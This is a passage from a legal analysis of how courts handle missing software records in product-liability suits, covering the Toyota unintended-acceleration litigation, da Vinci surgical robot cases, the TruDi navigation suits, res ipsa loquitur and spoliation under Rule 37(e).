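The software records a fault code only if it detects a fault, so a false signal that looks like an ordinary press of the pedal would not produce one. The part of the software that writes the codes may itself have failed. An error in a computer's working memory disappears when the driver switches the car off and on again, so an engineer who inspects the car the next day may find nothing wrong.

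### What NASA could and could not find

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked engineers at NASA, the space agency, whether Toyota's electronics could cause unintended acceleration in ordinary use. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) starts with the 426,911 complaints NHTSA received from drivers of all makes between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 831 in Camrys. Such reports were rare, at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. They increased after publicity but did not consistently increase when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

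The team chose the 2005 Camry for detailed study and had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs and source code. It ran automated tools over more than 280,000 lines of code, looking for paths that could open the throttle. It also built mathematical models of the critical functions and checked them on a bench rig with a real pedal, control module and throttle. NHTSA supplied six cars from owners who had complained, and the team exposed the cars to much stronger electromagnetic interference than carmakers' certification tests require. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

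NASA identified two hypothetical failures that could open the throttle without leaving a trouble code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the accelerator. The team found one such fault in a pedal from a complainant's car, where a "tin whisker", a fine crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly short-circuited the sensors. For the failure to occur, a second fault would also have had to form in exactly the right place, with the right resistance and at the right time. Warranty records did not show the pattern of trouble codes that would be expected if shorts like this were common.

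In the other hypothetical failure, the main processor would open the throttle by mistake while controlling fuel and ignition normally, and the monitor chip would not detect the error. The team searched the code for anything that could trigger this failure and found nothing.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. It did not rule them out, because no reasonable amount of testing can prove that such complex software has no errors. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer, Michael Kirsch, as saying that NASA had "found no evidence" of an electronic cause. The statement is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that NASA had cleared the software. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates vehicle safety, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely hard for independent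 experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

### Eighteen months in a secure room

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry down a highway off-ramp in Oklahoma when, by her account, she could not stop it. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died of injuries from the crash. Bookout spent five months recovering from head and back injuries. She and Schwarz's family sued Toyota.

Their main software expert was Michael Barr, who specialises in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines such as pacemakers and cars. He had already been working on the code for lawyers in many Toyota suits. His account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) describes a team of seven engineers who began in January 2012. They read the code over about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. They also had the source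 code for the monitor chip, which NASA had not received. Toyota had no copy of that code because the supplier, Denso, kept it.

In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr explained how one small error could take the throttle out of the driver's control. The main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that share the processor and should all keep running. The operating system tracked them in a table in memory. If a single bit in that table changed, the operating system could stop running one task while the others continued, a failure engineers call task death.

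The most important task was known publicly only as "Task X", which Powell (2014) describes as a stand-in for a function kept out of the public record. Task X calculated how far the throttle should open. It also ran all five of the module's fail-safe modes and was needed for most of the trouble codes. If it stopped running, its last throttle command would stay in memory, and a separate task would keep driving the motor to that position even if the driver released the accelerator. Most of the protections would also stop, and a restart would bring back all 24 tasks.

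To explain how the memory could change, Barr also reported several kinds of bug that can corrupt it, including a stack overflow. The stack is a block of memory for temporary data, and a program that puts too much there overwrites whatever lies next to it. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41 percent of the stack. Barr calculated 94 percent, not counting functions that call themselves, whose stack use is hard to predict.

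According to Barr, NASA had relied on other wrong information too. It believed that the software kept spare copies of all critical values and that the memory chip could correct flipped bits. Barr found that the throttle command had no spare copy and that the chip could not correct errors. If he was right, NASA's failure to find a path through the code is weaker evidence for Toyota than it seems.

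Much of Barr's other evidence concerned the quality of the code. The code had more than 11,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change, and 67 functions that scored as "untestable" on a standard measure of complexity. This evidence supports a claim that Toyota was careless and makes it more likely that the code had undiscovered bugs, but it does not show that such a bug affected Bookout's car.

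### Stopping a task on purpose

In a fault-injection test, an engineer deliberately puts an error into a working system and observes the result. Steven Loudon, another of the claimants' experts, did this with the tasks in Toyota's software. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph after a task stopped running, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds.

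Loudon ran another test at about 45 mph, with the brake lightly on when Task X stopped running. The accelerator no longer had any effect. The monitor chip had a check that could cut the engine, but only if the brake signal changed. Because the brake was already on, the check worked only after the driver took his foot completely off the brake pedal, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car. Toyota maintained that pressing the brake properly would always close the throttle.

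Barr's table of results, drawn from tests by Loudon and Toyota's expert Ashish Arora, covers the death of each of the 24 tasks on its own. Fifteen of the deaths went undetected in at least one test, and only one death triggered the automatic reset that Barr thought should have followed all of them. Tasks can also die together. Each task is either running or dead, so there are 2²⁴ possible combinations, or about 16.8 million, and the effect of each may depend on the car's speed and what the driver does next.

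These tests were good evidence against the argument that Toyota's fail-safes would catch any such error. They could not show how often a software task stops running on the road, or whether one ever had, because Loudon had made the tasks stop himself. Barr's slides contain no estimate of the frequency either.

### The skid marks and the verdict

Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific software defect with complete certainty. He argued, mainly by elimination, that a software failure was more likely than any other cause. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and no inspection had found a mechanical fault. He also relied on an account, attributed to Schwarz, of an alert driver using the brakes.

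The physical evidence included two black skid marks on the off-ramp. Graham Esdale, one of the claimants' lawyers, told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away", because they showed that Bookout was braking. But according to NZ Herald, Toyota's lawyer, Randolph Bibb, theorized that Bookout first pumped the accelerator by mistake and pressed the brake only when it was too late.

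Skid marks can show that a car was braking when it made them, but not which pedal the driver had pressed a few seconds earlier. The stopping distance was more useful for deciding between the two accounts. Another expert, McCort, concluded that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, which would mean the engine was still pulling against the brakes. However, this calculation depends on how hard the driver was braking.

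An open throttle also makes braking harder. The Camry's brakes used engine vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot. An open throttle reduces that vacuum, and pumping the pedal can use up what is left. At NASA's request, NHTSA showed that a 2005 Camry with its throttle partly open and no vacuum could slow down from up to 30 mph at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, but this took 112 pounds of force on the pedal. An expert in another Toyota case put normal braking at four or five pounds. A driver could therefore press the brake much harder than usual and feel that it was doing nothing.

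In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages, so no appeals court reviewed Barr's evidence. Jurors stayed to talk with the judge and the claimants' lawyers, and Esdale left convinced that the jurors had been ready to punish Toyota. The verdict does not show whether they accepted the theory about Task X or only believed that Bookout had been braking.

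### A claim without a named bug

That same month, a federal judge in California had to decide whether a similar claim could go to trial. On April 15, 2009, Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild" and sped up no matter how hard she braked. The car crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and struck a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She died in 2012 of disputed causes, and her estate continued the suit.

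The theory about Task X did not fit her account very well, because if the task had stopped running while the car was standing still, the throttle should have stayed almost closed. The experts later found an error that would have fitted much better, which Barr called the "full throttle bug". Under certain conditions, including low voltage, it could set the throttle to 84 degrees, fully open, even from a standstill.

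Barr dated the discovery to about May 14, 2013, a month after the deadline for the first expert reports, and he did not submit his report on it until August 1, after expert discovery had closed. Judge Selna (2013) struck out the report in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* He acknowledged that reviewing "millions of lines of code" was an unenviable task but held that it did not excuse the delay.

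In October, Judge Selna (2013) barred every expert in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing* from discussing the bug, for a different reason. Carl Muckenhirn, the expert who first described it, had said that it could be tested, but nobody had tested it. Selna reasoned that Rule 702 normally requires experts to test a theory if they can. He was more lenient about memory corruption in general, because there were too many possible failures to test them all and he would not require experts to "test the untestable".

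Selna therefore let the experts explain how tasks can die, how memory errors spread and where Toyota's design was vulnerable. One of them was Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor who also testified in Oklahoma, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013). Koopman criticized the design for passing the signals from both pedal sensors through the same converter. If that converter failed, the two readings could agree and both be wrong. But Selna did not let any expert testify that the software had caused the crash. Barr could not discuss the death of Task X specifically, because it did not fit a car that started from a full stop.

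Toyota asked for summary judgment because the estate could not identify the defect or trace it to this crash. Judge Selna denied the request on the design and warning claims. Georgia law does not require a claimant to identify the exact defect, and its courts had allowed circumstantial evidence of a manufacturing defect when the evidence had been lost through no fault of the claimant. In one of those cases, a blowout had destroyed the part of the tyre where the fault might have been. Selna predicted that Georgia's highest court would also allow circumstantial evidence of a design defect if the software left no trace.

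He also explained that the Camry's software did not keep track of its failures, so the absence of a recorded failure was inconclusive rather than evidence in Toyota's favor.

### From "it could happen" to "it happened"

The obvious objection is that the ruling lets jurors infer that the software failed from evidence that it could have failed. Selna had found the link between the possible defects and the crash too weak for the experts to give an opinion on it, so it seems odd to let jurors with no technical training decide whether it existed. A federal court in Georgia relied on much the same argument in 2012 when it ended *Justice v. Ford*, a suit over a garage fire. Selna accepted that *Justice* would have decided the matter if it had been binding, but he thought it did not reflect the decisions of Georgia's own courts.

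He answered that the jurors would have St. John's sworn testimony that she did not press the accelerator, as well as the experts' opinions about what could have happened. If they believed her, something in the car must have opened the throttle, and the experts only had to show that the software was a plausible cause. This reasoning is close to the malfunction doctrine, except that the jury first had to decide whether the car had malfunctioned at all.

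The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on the memory of one driver, who could have pressed the wrong pedal without realising it. Data from the car's recorder could not establish whether that happened. The recorder showed an impact speed of 44 to 48 mph, while the estate's own reconstruction expert calculated that the car could have reached 51 mph at full throttle. He thought the difference meant that either the throttle was not fully open or the brakes were slowing the car.

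Selna also drew on a Restatement example in which the steering wheel of a nearly new car suddenly spins. An expert lists four defects that could have caused it but cannot say which one did, and the driver can still win. The comparison is imperfect because the expert in the example testifies that a defect caused the accident, and nobody was allowed to give that testimony for St. John.

Still, the stricter rule would have a drawback, because a carmaker would be safer from lawsuits if its software recorded nothing than if it logged its errors accurately. The court in the Coates airbag suit expected an internal examination from the claimant, but one would not have helped St. John's estate, whose experts had read the code in detail and could not recover a memory error that the car had never saved.

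### What limits a code review

Cost is the first practical obstacle. Most injured people could not come close to affording seven engineers working over 18 months, and the $3 million awarded in Oklahoma may not have justified the expense. Barr's team worked for many claimants at once, including car owners whose claims for lost value Toyota settled for about $1.6 billion, according to Insurance Journal. Someone hurt by a less common product would probably have no other claimants to share the cost with.

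Secrecy orders protect a company's legitimate interest in its code, but they also make the evidence hard to check. Other engineers could not enter the room in Maryland to repeat Barr's analysis. The restrictions can also hinder the experts. When Toyota's lawyers questioned Muckenhirn, he could not remember all the conditions that triggered the full throttle bug because he did not have the code in front of him. Selna did not hold this against him.

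The code an expert examines also has to match the code in the car at issue. Barr's team had software from about nine model years, and his slides concerned the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. NHTSA's braking demonstration used a six-cylinder version. In the St. John case, one expert cited earlier incidents involving 2007 Camrys because those cars had "mostly the same code involved". That similarity was enough for Selna to admit the incidents as evidence that Toyota had notice of a problem. It would be much less convincing as proof of a particular bug, since changing a single line can introduce or remove an error.

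Even when experts have the right code, finding a possible fault in it does not establish that the fault occurred. The Camry had not saved its software's inputs or outputs, so the experts could not rerun the software as others had rerun B2C2's trading program.

More road testing would not easily have closed that gap. Toyota reported about 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010, and NASA estimated that drivers reported about one unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, Toyota's testing would have had roughly a one-in-forty chance of producing even one. Drivers do not report every incident, and some of the reported ones must have been pedal mistakes, so the true rate of software failures could be higher, lower or zero. NASA never found a Toyota that would repeatedly produce a large throttle opening on its own.

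## Surgical robot cases decided without the machine's record

In several injury suits over surgical robots, the courts had no log of what the software had done and, unlike the experts in the Toyota suits, no source code either. They worked from surgeons' notes, medical records and doctors' opinions, and the results depended largely on what a judge would let a doctor infer.

These suits concerned the da Vinci, a robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon controls it from a console, watching video from inside the patient and moving a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms hold instruments that enter the body through small incisions, and a computer makes the instruments follow the surgeon's hands.

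The surgeon chooses each movement, so the da Vinci is only partly an automated system. It acts on its own mainly when it checks itself. Intuitive states that the robot may stop automatically if someone operates it unsafely or if it detects a serious error. A court may need to know why the robot stopped, or whether an instrument moved as the surgeon directed or leaked electricity.

### Who can read the robot's logs

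The robot displays fault messages and keeps system logs, and hospitals sometimes save the video. Some public evidence about the logs comes from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The *Citizen Petition* (2026), which asks the FDA to seek a recall of the newest model over power failures, quotes 15 of these reports. In several, hospital staff phone Intuitive's support engineers during an operation and describe what the robot is displaying.

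In one report, a hospital lost power and the robot restarted with an error code. The staff could not open the logs on the screen, and the system logs "were not available". They detached the robot by hand and finished the operation without it. In another report, Intuitive inspected the robot and traced the failure to a component that had permanently stopped working.

Intuitive's engineers are better placed than a patient to find out what went wrong. A patient who sues can ask for the robot's logs in discovery, but needs an expert to interpret them. There seems to be no published figure for how often Intuitive reviews the logs after an injury, or how often claimants obtain them. The rulings in the *Mracek*, *Pierre*, *Mendoza* and *Trump* suits do not discuss a log from the robot. Perhaps nobody asked for one, or the logs held nothing useful.

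### The robot that stopped during surgery

On June 9, 2005, Roland Mracek had his cancerous prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. His surgeon, David McGinnis, had told him that they would use the da Vinci robot to minimise the risk of erectile dysfunction.

Kelly (2009), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, quotes the operative report written by the surgeon, McGinnis. Partway through the operation, the robot began displaying fault and error messages. The team restarted it, made some progress and had to stop again. They phoned technical support, and a da Vinci representative came into the room to help. One arm seemed to be malfunctioning, so they moved another into its place, but that worked only for a while.

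McGinnis then tried to use the robot just to hold the camera, but the staff could not move the camera arm even by hand. He gave up on the robot at about 10:45 and had ordinary laparoscopic (keyhole) equipment running at about 11:30.

A week later, Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He was left with erectile dysfunction and persistent pain, and he sued Intuitive.

In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, there was little doubt about what the robot had done, because the surgical team and a da Vinci representative had all watched it fail. The cause was less clear, and Barry (2010) pointed out that the operative report described the malfunction but did not discuss its cause.

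Mracek had no expert report and argued that he did not need one, because a robot that flashes error messages and shuts down is obviously defective. Kelly compared two earlier cases. In one, jurors could see for themselves that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades needed a guard. In the other, they could not judge the design of a bread truck's bumper without an expert. He thought a surgical robot was even more complicated than the truck. This seems right, because a machine that stops when it detects a fault may be doing what its designers intended, and the fault might lie in a broken part or in how the staff set up the robot.

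Mracek also relied on the malfunction doctrine but offered nothing to rule out other reasonable causes. Intuitive said the operation had involved many medical decisions and other equipment, any of which could have been responsible. That explains the injury better than it explains the error messages, since a surgeon's medical judgment would not normally make a robot's arm stop working.

Mracek's bigger problem was the lack of evidence that the malfunction had caused his injury. He said that his surgeon and his urologist would testify, but neither had written that the robot's failure had harmed him. The urologist had described the operation as "very successful", with erectile dysfunction as the only remaining problem. Kelly found no evidence that Mracek would have avoided the condition if the robot had worked, and granted summary judgment. The appeals court agreed in 2010, and Barry treated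 the lack of evidence on causation as the most important reason.

Erectile dysfunction is a common complication of prostate removal by any method. A complete log might have shown which part failed, but Mracek would still have needed a doctor to explain how a 45-minute delay or the change in technique had injured him.

### Invisible cracks in the scissors

Later suits concerned Hot Shears, a brand of electrically heated scissors that the robot holds. The scissors cut tissue and seal it with an electric current, which passes from the tip through the patient's body to a pad. Insulation on the shaft is supposed to keep the current from escaping elsewhere.

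In May 2013, Intuitive recalled the scissors because cracks could form in the shaft. Current could leak through a crack and burn nearby tissue outside the surgeon's view. The cracks were invisible without magnification, so a surgeon could use a damaged pair without knowing it.

Donna Mendoza and Candy Trump each had a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) with the recalled model. Mendoza went to an emergency room with a blocked bowel three days after her operation in October 2011. Trump went home in good condition the day after hers, in July 2012, but the stitched upper end of her vagina later came open. Both sued Intuitive in California, and Judge Lucy Koh heard both cases.

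Their medical expert, the gynaecologist Helen Salsbury, had no information about the condition of the scissors used in either operation. She relied on differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an illness, rules out those without plausible evidence and picks the most likely of the rest. Salsbury ruled out surgical error, the patients' own risk factors and several ways in which heat from normal use could reach the wrong tissue, which left a defect in the da Vinci system as the only remaining cause on her list.

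In *Mendoza v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, Intuitive objected that Mendoza's expert, Salsbury, had made incomplete lists of possible causes. Intuitive's experts thought that Mendoza's bowel had most likely become blocked because of adhesions, places where tissues abnormally stick together. In an April 2020 ruling on the experts, Judge Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Salsbury had not considered adhesions but admitted her testimony anyway. The surgeon had seen adhesions during the operation but none on the bowel, and an expert does not have to rule out every alternative cause.

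In Trump's case, Intuitive's expert blamed a combination of smoking, early menopause caused by surgery, low body weight, constipation, an infection and sexual intercourse after the operation. Salsbury had considered only two of these. She rejected smoking because hundreds of smokers have hysterectomies and the vagina usually heals well unless something has burned it, and she rejected intercourse because Trump had waited two months.

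In *Trump v. Intuitive Surgical Inc*, issued the same day, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted her 33 years of practice as a sufficient basis for both judgments. Koh treated the other four factors as matters of weight and left them for cross-examination. A similar opinion might face closer scrutiny today under the 2023 version of Rule 702.

Differential diagnosis is weaker when the possible causes leave the same signs. If a surgeon touches the wrong tissue with hot scissors and does not notice, the patient may have a burn and the operative report may mention nothing unusual. A cracked shaft may have the same result.

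### What the experts could say about the defect

Koh also allowed Salsbury to testify that the injuries indicated a defect similar to those already reported in the da Vinci. Intuitive objected that she was not qualified to discuss design or manufacturing and could not name a faulty design feature. Koh thought her experience of hundreds of robot-assisted hysterectomies, together with the recall documents and the medical literature, was enough.

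The claimants' engineer, Roger Odell, argued that the scissors should have had active electrode monitoring, which is meant to cut the power when current leaks from the shaft. Koh admitted this opinion, although only about 5 percent of hospitals had adopted the technology and Odell knew of no study comparing the scissors with and without it. Odell could not testify about the tip cover, a separate piece of insulation, because the claimants had agreed not to ask him about it.

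Odell had designed the monitoring system himself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Pierre v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2020), and jurors could reasonably take that into account. But if the system works as he described, it would protect patients and also alert the surgeon, through a sudden loss of power, that current might be leaking. That loss of power would be better evidence than anyone had in these cases.

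### From the doctor's opinion to a jury

In June 2020, Judge Koh allowed most of Trump's claims in *Trump v. Intuitive Surgical Inc* to go to trial (Koh, 2020). Intuitive argued that nobody had direct evidence of a crack in the scissors used on Trump. Koh replied that California law lets a claimant prove a manufacturing defect with circumstantial evidence. Trump had Salsbury's opinion, the recall of the same model, and Intuitive's statement that the cracks were invisible to the naked eye, which would explain why her surgeon had noticed nothing.

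Intuitive's expert also said that a crack in the insulation would not have been near the injured tissue. Koh left that dispute to the jury. The claim about warnings survived too, although Trump's lawyers had never asked her surgeon under oath whether a better warning would have changed what he did. Only the product claims about the tip cover failed.

Koh had ruled for Mendoza on similar grounds two days earlier. The defence lawyer Eric Alexander argued on a blog about drug and device litigation that the recall had made the judge less demanding about the rest of Mendoza's evidence. The scissors are supposed to produce heat, so even a proven burn would not show that this pair was cracked, and Mendoza's records did not document a burn to the bowel.

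The ruling in Trump's case is open to much the same criticism. It doesn't give the share of recalled scissors that had cracks, which affects how likely it is that a crack caused the burn. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a thousand was cracked and that surgeons accidentally caused burns with uncracked scissors in one operation in a hundred. Even if every cracked pair burned somebody, a burn would still be about ten times as likely to have come from an uncracked pair. Salsbury had considered burns from normal use and ruled them out, so the argument depended mostly on her reasons for doing so.

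### A surgery video without a witness

Three months before these rulings, a federal judge in Florida ended a similar suit. Elmitha Pierre suffered bowel damage during a hysterectomy in January 2014. The surgeon, Yat-Min Chen, used a redesigned version of the scissors, which Intuitive had introduced after the recall. Pierre alleged that the new insulation was also defective and had let an electric arc reach her bowel.

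Her lawyers named Chen as an expert who would support this theory, but he testified that he had seen neither an arc nor a defect. He said that at the time of the injury he had been applying current only through a different instrument, a pair of forceps. He thought it more likely that energy from the forceps had reached the bowel through a metal suction tube.

Chen had shown a video of the operation to Pitter, who taught an advanced course offered by Intuitive. According to Chen, Pitter thought that an arc had probably caused the damage but did not identify the instrument it came from. Pitter had since died. Judge Rodolfo Ruiz excluded Pitter's remarks as hearsay and would not let Chen repeat the conclusion as his own. As a treating doctor without a written expert report, Chen could give only the opinions he had formed while treating Pierre.

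Another expert could have watched the video and written a report, but the report might not have settled the matter. Chen testified that an arc happens so quickly that it is hard to tell whether it came from the tip of the scissors or the shaft. An arc from the tip would not show that the insulation had failed.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether the design was defective, but granted summary judgment because Pierre could not show that a defect had injured her. Under its appeals court's precedents, differential diagnosis alone cannot prove causation at summary judgment. Koh's court is in a different circuit, which is more willing to leave such opinions to a jury. The outcomes also differed because Salsbury had blamed a defect in both of her cases, while Pierre's only medical witness had suggested another cause.

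### Training and warnings

Some claims against a robot's maker do not depend on whether the robot malfunctioned. In September 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017) reports that Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the da Vinci, both under supervision. Taylor's surgery was his first unsupervised operation with the robot.

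Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. In its guidelines for prostate operations, it recommended patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. Intuitive also warned that patients should lie tilted steeply head down, but because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not position him that way.

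During the operation, Taylor suffered a tear in the wall of his rectum. Bildsten switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor's lungs and kidneys failed for a time, and he was left incontinent and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled before trial. The trial judge dismissed every claim against Intuitive except failure to warn. The evidence on that claim came from manuals, training requirements and people who knew how surgeons learn to use the robot. Witnesses said that a surgeon needs between 150 and 250 procedures to become confident with it. Intuitive's expert testified that the surgeon, Bildsten, had been negligent, and the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing him.

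The Washington Supreme Court vacated that verdict in 2017 because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. Intuitive had relied on the rule that a maker can satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Justice Owens answered that the hospital needed the warnings for a different purpose, to decide how much training to require. She compared Intuitive to an aircraft maker, which gives the manual to the airline as well as the pilots.

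A perfect log of the robot's movements would have added little here. It might have shown how the instrument tore the rectum, but not what the hospital, Harrison, knew about the risks when it approved Bildsten after two supervised operations. The estate would also have to prove that a warning to the hospital would have made a difference. Harrison might have required more supervised operations, as at least two other hospitals in the state did, but they required only three or four.

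### Counting reports of other incidents

When claimants have no record of their own operation, they often turn to reports about other people's operations. The FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must file these reports, but the FDA cannot compel doctors to file them. Claims Journal described a Bloomberg review in 2013 that found dozens of injuries in da Vinci operations that had gone unreported for years. Other injuries mentioned in legal papers were missing from the database altogether.

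In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues studied adverse event reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They built a program to extract information from the text of the reports, then counted the types of malfunction and their effects on patients. They also compared the number of reports with the number of operations, overall and by surgical specialty.

The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises the results, which cover 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported deaths and injuries was fairly stable at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

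The most common malfunction, in 14.7 percent of reports, was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient. Electrical arcing appeared in 10.5 percent, unintended activation of an instrument in 8.6 percent and system or software errors in 5 percent. About one report in ten described an interrupted operation, as in Mracek's case. The surgeon usually then continued without the robot.

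These figures are useful evidence that arcing and sudden shutdowns happen and that Intuitive could have known about them, but they are much less useful for estimating how often these failures happen. If hospitals reported only half of all injuries, the true rate would be twice the reported rate. A steady rate could mean that safety stayed the same, or that safety and reporting habits both changed. The reported rate of complications was about twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, but those operations are often more dangerous with or without a robot. A report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it.

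Even finding the relevant reports can be difficult. The *Citizen Petition* describes a MAUDE search for power failures in da Vinci robots that returned 2,435 results. Limiting the search to reports received since the start of 2025 left 928, and only 50 of these carried the regulatory number of the newest model. Based on a reading of those 50, the petition concludes that at least 17 and possibly as many as 35 involved the problem it was investigating. It adds that the search probably missed others, because some reports have the wrong number or none.

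Judges have treated the reports with similar caution. Odell cited 16 of them in the California cases, and Koh allowed this because Odell also had other evidence. She noted that courts had excluded experts who relied on such reports alone. In Florida, Ruiz accepted reports about the redesigned scissors as some evidence that the design was risky. But he refused to treat them as evidence that an arc had occurred during Pierre's operation, because the other surgeries might have been quite different. His reasoning resembles the test for similar accidents in car cases.

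### The TruDi navigation suits

Incident counts have also become part of a dispute about AI in surgery. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker at the time, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning program to it in 2021.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

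Two of the injured patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. Each had a stroke after a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was damaged during sinus surgery, Ralph in 2022 and Fernihough in 2023. They allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Ralph's suit also claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to the injuries, and that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. When Reuters described the suits, no court had decided whether the software caused either stroke.

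The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the counts alone cannot show that AI was responsible. The number of operations may have grown as more hospitals bought the system, and nobody can calculate a rate for either period without that number. Publicity about AI may have encouraged people to report problems they would previously have ignored. Other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. A navigation display can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because staff misaligned the scan with the patient's head.

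Even reliable evidence that the injury rate rose would not show what happened to Ralph and Fernihough. Their experts would need to know where the display showed the instrument, where it actually was, and whether the machine-learning program had affected the displayed position. If TruDi saved its display and the software's outputs, an expert could compare them with scans of the damaged artery. Otherwise, much would again depend on what the surgeon remembered seeing.

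## Who bears the burden when the record is missing

A court must decide a lawsuit even when nobody knows what a machine did. If the evidence is insufficient, the side with the burden of proof loses, and in an injury suit that is normally the injured person. Mracek lost for lack of proof even though a surgical team had watched the robot fail.

How harsh that result seems depends on why the record is missing. The maker may never have built a log into its product, may have lost the log, or may have it and refuse to hand it over. American, English and EU law each shift some of the risk to the maker, but they do so much less when the record never existed than when somebody lost or withheld it.

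### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a Liverpool flour dealer's building and hit a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court still ruled for him, because barrels do not normally fall out of buildings unless someone is careless, and the dealer's staff were in charge of this one. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

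American courts adopted the rule of res ipsa loquitur. In most states, the claimant has to show that the accident was of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm. Many courts also look for evidence that the claimant did not contribute to the accident. The jury may then infer negligence but does not have to, and the burden of proof usually stays with the claimant. The malfunction doctrine is similar, but the jury infers a defect in the product, and the maker's conduct does not matter.

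Automated systems fit both of the main conditions poorly. In the hypothetical crash on the tarred road, the carmaker had given up control of the car long before, and a garage could have damaged a sensor since. The van's driver could reply that the carmaker never gave up control of the steering software, because only the carmaker can change it, often through over-the-air updates. That reply helps only if the software was at fault, not the sensor.

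The other difficulty is that jurors know from experience how barrels behave, but not how often carefully tested steering software fails. Even a careful company can release a program with a fault that appears only under a rare combination of conditions, as the Tokyo High Court accepted in the Mizuho case. A wrong turn of the wheel is therefore better evidence of a defect than of negligence.

### Lost data and Rule 37(e)

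Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The duty normally begins when the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which for a carmaker may be the day it hears of a fatal crash. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. The current version of the rule took effect in December 2015.

The judge first has to find that the party should have kept the data for the lawsuit, that it lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps, and that nothing can restore or replace it. The rule would not have applied to Tesla's missing collision snapshot once it was recovered from the forensic copy. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order only the measures needed to cure that harm. The judge might, for instance, let the claimant's lawyers tell the jury that a log existed and that the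 company lost it.

A judge may impose harsher measures only after finding that the party that lost the data meant to deprive its opponent of the data's use in the lawsuit, and even serious carelessness does not meet that test. If the judge finds such intent, the judge may presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

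Before 2015, some federal appeals courts also allowed judges to give the jury this instruction when data was lost through negligence. The committee that drafted the new version explained that someone who deliberately wipes a file probably expected it to hurt their case. It said that forgetting to switch off automatic deletion does not suggest this, and that the lost file might even have helped the person who lost it. The committee also wanted to stop companies from keeping far too much data, at great expense, out of fear of sanctions.

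This is a convincing account of what a jury can logically infer, but a less satisfactory way of sharing out the loss, because a claimant may still lose for lack of proof if the opponent carelessly let a server overwrite the only log. Intent is also hard to establish, and a claimant usually has to infer it from the circumstances. For example, it would look suspicious if the company had saved logs from other crashes when they cleared it, or if it deleted the log a week after a letter from the family's lawyer.

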